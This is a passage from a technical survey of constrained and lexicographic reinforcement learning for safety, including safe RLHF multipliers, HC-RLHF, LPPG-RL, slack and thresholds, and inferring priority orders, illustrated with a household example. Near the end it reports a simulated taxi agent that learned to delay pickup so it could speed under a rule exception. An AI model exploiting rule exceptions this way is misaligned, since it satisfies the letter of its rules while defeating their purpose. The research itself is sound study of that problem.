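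Applying the limit to every answer also changes how the multiplier behaves. The average of max(c, 0) can't fall below zero, so a policy can at best meet the constraint exactly, and the multiplier may not settle at a fixed value. Peng and colleagues let the multiplier rise, up to a ceiling, whenever there are unsafe answers, and never let it fall. The result is similar to the large fixed weight in the previous section, but it applies only to harm above the threshold. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a fixed penalty from the start.

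Most work in 2026 has kept the moving multiplier and applied it to newer training methods. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds it to a method that scores each answer against others to the same question. *SafeDojo* (2026) adapts this approach to models that control robots, on the grounds that a penalty with a hand-picked weight sets no real boundary. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) combines chosen weights for objectives that developers are willing to trade off with multipliers for those that must reach a threshold.

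Weights also work better in language-model training than they did for the household, because developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose the household likewise starts by tossing a fair coin to choose between work and rest, and incurs a small penalty for departing from those odds. When food has a weight of 2.5, work and rest still tie, so the household has no reason to depart, and the equal mixture becomes the only best policy. A single weight can then pick out a mixture, provided the engineer knows which weight to use.

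*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses this. Its method leaves the trained model unchanged and shifts probability towards answers whose reward minus λ times their cost is high. Finding the best policy then only requires finding one number, λ. The constraint still limits only the average cost.

Developers also have to estimate the average cost from a limited number of answers, so a model may pass by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF, which divides the training questions into two groups. It trains the model on the first group under a deliberately strict constraint, which adds a margin for error to the average cost. It then uses the second group to calculate an upper bound that the true average should exceed at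 most, say, 10 percent of the time. If the bound is above the threshold, the method returns "No Solution Found" and the developers decide what to do. They could go back to the original model, an option that a household with too little food doesn't have.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. A method that failed 10 percent of the time would have had about a 4 percent chance of doing the same. In another test, Chittepu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model once at each of five safety thresholds. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. Safety is judged by a model's average harm score, so a model can pass and still give some harmful answers. The guarantee also assumes that users ask the kinds of questions found in the training data, but people seeking harmful answers may not.

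These experiments used small models. The largest that Peng and colleagues trained has 7 billion parameters, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) tested a new algorithm on the Safe RLHF problem with a 70-million-parameter model. The experiments are better evidence about how average and per-answer limits differ than about how well either would work in the largest commercial models.

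## What do lexicographic and other multi-objective methods offer?

Lexicographic methods rank the objectives in advance, and the ranking determines which need will not be fully met when a household cannot meet all its constraints. The program keeps a separate estimate of the return on each objective, and the basic algorithm uses these estimates one at a time.

1. Estimate every action's expected return on each objective.
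2. Keep the actions that are best on the top objective and discard the rest.
3. Among those, keep the actions that are best on the next objective, and so on down the list.
4. If several actions are left at the end, choose any of them.

Suppose the household has three plans for the next ten days, valued at (9.0, 1), (8.9, 50) and (6, 100). The first number in each pair is the expected number of days with enough water, and the second is the hours of films.

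| Rule for water | Plans left after comparing water | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | (9.0, 1) | (9.0, 1) |
| Threshold of 8 | (9.0, 1) and (8.9, 50) | (8.9, 50) |
| Threshold of 5 | All three | (6, 100) |
| Slack of 0.2 | (9.0, 1) and (8.9, 50) | (8.9, 50) |

Under strict priority, the household gives up 49 hours of films to gain 0.1 days of water. With a slack of 0.2 days, every plan that supplies within 0.2 days of the most water available remains an option.

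The threshold of 8 and the slack of 0.2 lead to the same choice here, but would lead to different choices in a drought. If every plan provided two fewer days of water, none would reach the threshold, so the household would choose the plan with the most water, (7.0, 1). With slack, it would still choose (6.9, 50). A threshold relaxes the priority on water only once the need is met, whereas slack lets the household give up the same amount of water however little it has.

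### From filtering actions to adjusting policies

Shakerinava and colleagues credit Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári with an early study of lexicographic reinforcement learning in 1998. Its algorithm could already handle thresholds. In 2015 Wray and co-authors adapted value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly recalculates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. They proved that their version converges if each objective has some slack.

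Slack at every decision can add up to a large loss. If each decision may give up 0.2 of the return on water, the total loss can reach 0.2/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, that is 20. To keep the total loss within 0.2, the engineer could allow only 0.002 per decision.

In 2022 Skalse and co-authors published a family of lexicographic algorithms and proved that the algorithms converge. Some filter actions by their estimated values. Others adjust the policy directly, which is useful when a program can't list every possible action, for example because a robot can turn a joint by any amount.

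Qiu and colleagues developed this second approach in November 2025 with a method called LPPG-RL. The policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called parameters. Each objective has a gradient g, the direction in which changing the parameters raises that objective fastest. A small change in direction d raises the objective if the product g·d is positive and lowers it if the product is negative. The method looks for the direction closest to the gradient of the lowest-priority objective, subject to

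gᵢ·d ≥ 0

for every objective i with higher priority.

Suppose there are only two parameters, and the gradients are (1, 0) for water and (−1, 1) for films. Following the films gradient would reduce the water supply, because the dot product of the two gradients is −1. The method removes the part of the films gradient that conflicts with water and moves in the direction (0, 1). The water supply then stays the same, at least for small steps, and films improve half as fast as they would have.

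With several higher objectives, removing a conflict with one can bring back a conflict with another. Qiu and colleagues therefore repeat the corrections using Dykstra's projection, which converges on the closest acceptable direction. With three objectives, this took about 0.9 milliseconds per calculation, compared with 18 or more for general-purpose software, but it was no longer faster with 100 objectives.

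Sometimes the program can't move in any acceptable direction. To keep it learning, each update uses only the top N objectives, with N chosen at random. If the program still can't move, it drops the lowest of these objectives and tries again.

In the simplest test, a simulated agent had to stay on a square map, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal behind it, in that order of priority. The table gives average returns over ten runs. The best possible returns are 100 for staying on the map and 0 for avoiding the obstacle.

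| Method | Staying on the map | Avoiding the obstacle | Reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tercan and Prabhu's method | 100 | −19 | 714 |
| Skalse and co-authors' method | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| LPPG-RL without the random choice of N | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| LPPG-RL | 98 | 0 | 427 |

Only the full method kept the agent out of the obstacle, but it ranks last in a strict lexicographic comparison of these returns, because 98 is less than 100. Qiu and colleagues attribute the gap to leftover random exploration and count the task as completed, which means they judge a lexicographic method by thresholds.

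They also tested a map with two goals. The agent earned 587 from the goal with higher priority and 459 from the other. When they swapped the priorities, it earned 591 and 426, so its behaviour followed the order they set.

In another experiment, a simulated human figure was trained to stay upright, move forward and save effort, in that order of priority. LPPG-RL scored 543 for staying upright, while ordinary training on a weighted sum scored 571. LPPG-RL scored much higher for moving forward (108 against 62) and used less effort. The difference in staying upright was within the variation between runs, but the result is not a clear win for strict priority. Qiu and colleagues also think the default weights in the comparison were poorly chosen, so better weights might have erased LPPG-RL's lead.

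### Putting the worst step first

Filtering actions is still practical when there are only a few. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs* (Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues, 2025) uses it to plan a robot's route. The top objective is a low cost for the worst single step, and the next is a low total cost. A household might similarly care more about its worst day of water shortage than about its total shortage over a month.

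The robot has to keep a record of its worst step so far, because a step with a penalty of 30 changes the maximum if the worst earlier penalty was 20 but not if it was 90. Zhang and colleagues add this record to the state, calculate the lowest expected penalty for the worst step, and keep all actions whose results are within a small slack of it. The planner then looks for the lowest total penalty among these actions.

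Under an objective of this kind, a robot could circle forever without reaching its destination, because after one step that costs 30, any number of further steps costing 30 or less would not worsen its result. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by limiting the number of steps, to 200 in their first example, and heavily penalizing late arrival.

Their examples use a grid divided in two, with one gateway that costs 90 and another that costs 30. Every other cell costs 20, and the robot sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell. It crossed through the lower-cost gateway both when its only objective was to limit the cost of its worst step and when it also had to visit several places in order at a low total cost. The examples show single routes and include no comparison with a weighted sum, so they illustrate the method but don't measure its advantage.

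### When nothing ties

Many routes share the same worst step, so the total cost can decide between them. In most problems, though, exact ties are rare, as they were between government budgets. A plan worth (9.0, 1) beats one worth (8.9999, 1000), so the hours of films don't affect what the household does.

Errors in the estimates make this worse. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, points out that a program that is still learning may value two actions at 0.999 and 0.998 when they are equally good on the top-ranked objective. Strict filtering then discards the second action, even if it is much better on everything else.

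*Beyond the Lower Bound* (Xue, Wan and colleagues, 2025) studies a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a noisy reward on each of several ranked objectives. The number of trials it needs to tell two options apart grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the difference between their average rewards. A gap ten times smaller therefore takes about a hundred times as many trials, and if two options tie exactly, no number of trials can prove it. The first of the paper's two algorithms avoids this problem because the engineer specifies in advance how many options tie at each level of the ranking.

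The other algorithm uses all the objectives at once. If two options provide almost the same amount of water but one provides far fewer films, the algorithm can discard the one with fewer films early. The algorithm's guarantee depends on a number λ. Compared with the best option, any other option's gain on a lower objective is at most λ times its largest loss on a higher one, so the guarantee weakens as λ grows. With two objectives, however, a weight above λ on the higher one would pick out the same best option, so the guarantee is strongest when a modest weight would also work.

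Projected gradients have a version of the same problem. The condition gᵢ·d ≥ 0 depends on the gradient's direction, not its length, so even when the water supply is almost perfect, a tiny gradient produced by noise rules out half of all possible changes to the policy. LPPG-RL can allow some slack in this condition, but Qiu and colleagues set the slack to zero in their experiments.

Engineers have to decide which differences between plans to ignore. A threshold creates ties among plans that meet the need, but not among plans that leave a household below it. Slack creates ties at any level by ignoring small differences in how well plans meet the need, so it can sacrifice a little of that need for a lower-ranked one.

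### Going round in circles

Slack can also bring back the cycle that arose when the household ignored differences of less than a litre. Suppose the household compares plans two at a time with slack of 0.2, and the three plans are worth (9.0, 1), (8.85, 2) and (8.7, 3). It prefers the second plan to the first and the third to the second, because each time the loss on the first objective is only 0.15 and the second objective improves. But it prefers the first plan to the third, because the difference of 0.3 on the first objective exceeds the slack.

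| Comparison | Difference in water | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|
| (9.0, 1) or (8.85, 2) | 0.15, ignored | (8.85, 2) |
| (8.85, 2) or (8.7, 3) | 0.15, ignored | (8.7, 3) |
| (9.0, 1) or (8.7, 3) | 0.3, decisive | (9.0, 1) |

Each plan loses to another, so the household has no best plan. Chance errors don't remove such cycles. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) gives an example in which the choices are random but each plan in the cycle still beats the next more than half the time.

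Sequential filtering avoids the cycle by comparing every plan with the best one available. The best supply is 9.0 days, so the algorithm keeps plans with at least 8.8 days. That leaves (9.0, 1) and (8.85, 2), and the algorithm chooses (8.85, 2) because it has one more film.

The drawback is that the choice depends on plans the household rejects. If (9.0, 1) becomes unavailable, the best supply is 8.85 days and the cut-off falls to 8.65. The household then switches from (8.85, 2) to (8.7, 3), even though its earlier choice is still available. A fixed threshold of 8.8 would have prevented the switch, but to set it the engineer would have to know in advance how much water is attainable.

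Alcaraz also suggests setting the tolerance as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst actions. In one of his examples, an agent ranks obeying rules above earning rewards, and its three actions are worth (0, 10), (−0.2, 15) and (−1, 20). With a tolerance of 10 percent, the cut-off for obeying the rules is −0.1, so the agent chooses the first action. Adding a terrible action worth (−10, 0), which nobody would take, widens the gap to 10 and lowers the cut-off to −1. The agent then accepts a serious violation and chooses (−1, 20).

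A tolerance that allows for estimation errors also permits real losses. Alcaraz trained a simulated taxi that had to stay off the pavement and gave one version a tolerance of one violation. That version cut across the pavement to save time, while the strict version obeyed the rule.

### Ranked objectives for a language model

Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, apply a priority order to a language model with about 30 billion parameters. Solving mathematical problems correctly came first, reasoning well second, and writing briefly third. They first trained specialist models, including one for correctness and reasoning and one for conciseness. The main model then wrote its own answers and learned from the specialists.

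1. If the final answer is wrong, the model learns to imitate the reasoning specialist.
2. If the answer is right but the reasoning scores below average for that question, it also learns from the reasoning specialist.
3. If both are satisfactory but the answer scores below average for conciseness, it learns from the conciseness specialist.
4. If the answer passes every test, the model stays as it is.

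This creates many ties, because answers are either right or wrong and the other tests only check whether a score is at least average. A further step, similar to LPPG-RL's projection, removes the parts of a specialist's correction that conflict with higher-priority specialists.

The table shows how much of the specialists' improvement each model kept on three mathematics competitions. A score of 0 percent means the model did no better than the original model, and 100 percent means it did as well as the best specialist.

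| Model | Accuracy | Reasoning | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked objectives | 103% | 103% | 47% |
| Specialists' parameters averaged, correctness counting double | 73% | 84% | 44% |
| Single reward that ignores reasoning and conciseness in wrong answers | 70% | 40% | 49% |
| Weighted sum, accuracy counting 25 times | −32% | −2% | 91% |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | −458% | −154% | 356% |
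| Reasoning specialist alone | 100% | 100% | 39% |

With equal weights, the model's answers became much shorter, and its accuracy fell from 71 to 56 percent. The ranked method kept the most accuracy of any method that combined the objectives. Yet the reasoning specialist alone did almost as well, so the procedure added about eight percentage points of conciseness. The margin of error for accuracy is wide, at roughly 15 percentage points.

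Jang and colleagues then tried five objectives and four specialists. The combined model kept 91 percent of the gain in accuracy and 89 percent of the gain in correct reasoning. It did slightly worse than the original model on two lower-ranked objectives, checking its work and reasoning efficiently. They concede that strict routing can neglect the lowest-ranked objectives. Going by the point estimates, someone who ranked the objectives strictly would have kept the specialist in correct reasoning instead of using the combined model.

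### Balancing objectives

An engineer who doesn't want to rank needs can try to balance them with a max-min rule, which chooses the plan whose worst-met objective is best met. To apply it to the three plans from the start of this section, the household has to put days of water and hours of films on a common scale. If ten days of water and 100 hours of films count as enough, the worst-met shares are 0.01, 0.5 and 0.6, and the household chooses (6, 100). If 20 hours of films are enough, the shares are 0.05, 0.89 and 0.6, and it chooses (8.9, 50). The rule needs no order of priority, but its result depends just as much on the thresholds.

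Max-min is one example of a non-linear score, which combines several returns in some way other than a weighted sum. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways to use such a score s. An engineer can average the returns and then score them, or score each outcome and then average:

s(E[R]) or E[s(R)]

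Here R is the list of returns and E stands for the average over possible outcomes.

Scoring each outcome before averaging suits needs better, as the earlier coin toss between water and food showed. If the toss gives the household 10 units of one and none of the other, averaging the amounts first gives a max-min score of 5, while scoring each outcome first gives 0.

Averaging first is also harder for a program to learn. GX-Chen and colleagues note that there is usually no unbiased way to estimate the gradient from samples. In the coin-toss example, if a program averages two sampled tosses, half the time they will match and it will calculate a score of 0. Otherwise it will calculate 5. Its estimates average 2.5 instead of the correct 5, so it would wrongly rank the toss below a plan that provides 4 units of each need for certain. Larger samples reduce this error but don't eliminate it.

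### Letting people choose from a list

Engineers can also have a program discard the dominated plans and let people choose from the rest. A plan is dominated if another plan is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. None of the household's three original plans is dominated, so the program would keep all three. It would discard a plan worth (5, 90) because (6, 100) is better on both objectives.

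Satiability shortens the list of plans the household has to consider by removing those whose only advantage is water it doesn't need. If eight days of water are enough, (9.0, 1) counts as (8, 1) and (8.9, 50) counts as (8, 50), so the second plan dominates the first.

The list of undominated plans gets longer as the number of objectives grows. Among 1,000 plans with independent random scores, an average of seven or eight are undominated with two objectives and about 29 with three. With ten needs, people might have to choose among hundreds. A program that searches for these plans by trying different weights will also miss any balanced plan that doesn't rank first under any set of weights.

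GX-Chen and colleagues propose a related approach for when the right reward is uncertain. A model produces several answers at once, and each possible reward function scores only the best of them. If the possible reward functions are equally likely and each favours a different answer, the best policy produces all these answers equally often. A user can then choose among the answers, although the model does not rank them.

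The methods respect different properties of needs.

| Method | Satiable needs | Non-substitutable needs | Strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lexicographic | No, more water always counts | No, extra water makes up for missing meals | Yes |
| Thresholded lexicographic | Yes | Yes | Yes, below the threshold |
| Lexicographic with slack | No | No | Only against losses larger than the slack |
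| Max-min within each outcome, capped at the thresholds | Yes | Yes | No |
| Other non-linear scores | If the score goes flat at the threshold | Depends on the score | Only in special cases |
| List of undominated plans | If the engineer caps the scores | People decide | People decide |

### Who sets the order?

In all these experiments, researchers chose the order of the objectives. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that LPPG-RL can't yet handle priorities that change. Alcaraz allows some flexibility by letting different parties, such as a taxi company and the police, supply reasons for or against applying a rule. For example, a taxi with a passenger may speed in the evening because it is late, unless it is in a city. The engineer still ranks the rules above the taxi's earnings and sets the tolerance. Exceptions also create new incentives. In one test, the taxi learned to wait until evening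 to collect its passenger, so it could drive fast without breaking a rule.

Researchers can also try to infer the order of people's objectives from their choices. Hüyük and colleagues assume that people judge one option significantly better than another on an objective only if the difference exceeds some threshold, and that a lower-ranked objective matters when the options don't differ significantly on the higher-ranked ones. Their method, LORI, estimates the objectives, their order and these thresholds from a record of which options people preferred.

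Researchers applied LORI to liver transplants in the United States, using data on 4,070 patients and 3,942 livers. Need was based on how long a patient would survive without a transplant, and benefit was how much longer the patient would live with one. In a single reward function fitted to the data, about 1.6 days of extra benefit made up for each day of greater need, however large the gap in need. In the preferences inferred by LORI, need came first, and once two patients' needs differed by more than about 65 days, it was almost impossible for any benefit to compensate.

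This matches the official procedure, which offers each liver according to how sick patients are and lets doctors decline it. The method therefore recovered a rule officials had already written down. It can't show whether they were right to put need first, and a large finite weight on big differences in need would also fit the records.

Even when a strict order exists, choices may not reveal it clearly. Hüyük and colleagues also simulated experts who judged cancer treatments first by whether patients' white blood cell counts stayed high enough, and then by tumour size. LORI predicted 92 percent of new choices correctly, compared with 89 percent for a single reward function. To tell a strict priority from a heavy weight, researchers need comparisons that set a tiny loss on one objective against a very large gain on another, and everyday decisions rarely include them.

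People may also be unable to compare two options. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets people answer that they prefer one option, prefer the other, find them equally good or cannot compare them. Someone who follows a lexicographic ordering can always compare two options, so if people often gave the last answer, that would be evidence against strict priority.

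The model scores each answer using the differences δ₁, δ₂ and so on between two options on d objectives. Higher scores make an answer more likely.

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Prefer the first option | (δ₁ + δ₂ + …)/2 |
| Prefer the second option | −(δ₁ + δ₂ + …)/2 |
| Equally good | α |
| Cannot compare | β + γ√d × standard deviation of the differences |

The numbers α, β and γ describe the person's general tendencies, and γ here is not a discount factor. When the objectives conflict more, the standard deviation is larger and the person is more likely to say that the options can't be compared.

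Drago and colleagues prove that, with enough varied comparisons, such answers reveal the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, the answers also reveal each objective, but not which is which or how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers equally well. For example, differences between two options of (3, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, 2) have the same sum and standard deviation, so the model predicts the same answers for both. If water is the first objective, the answers don't reveal whether the preferred option provides more water or less.

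This is partly due to the model. A person who checked each objective separately would prefer the first option outright if the differences were (3, 0, 0) but might hesitate if they were (−1, 2, 2). A model that used this distinction might learn more from the same answers. But Drago and colleagues show that no model with the basic properties they require has a bowl-shaped error function when there are several objectives, so training can get stuck on a solution that isn't the best one.

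*LEMUR* (2026) collects each teacher's preferences separately, so it doesn't have to separate the objectives. It learns one reward function per teacher, then trains a set of policies that trade these off differently. If one teacher judges the water supply and another judges the films, the program can learn what each of them wants, but their answers don't show whose objective should come first.
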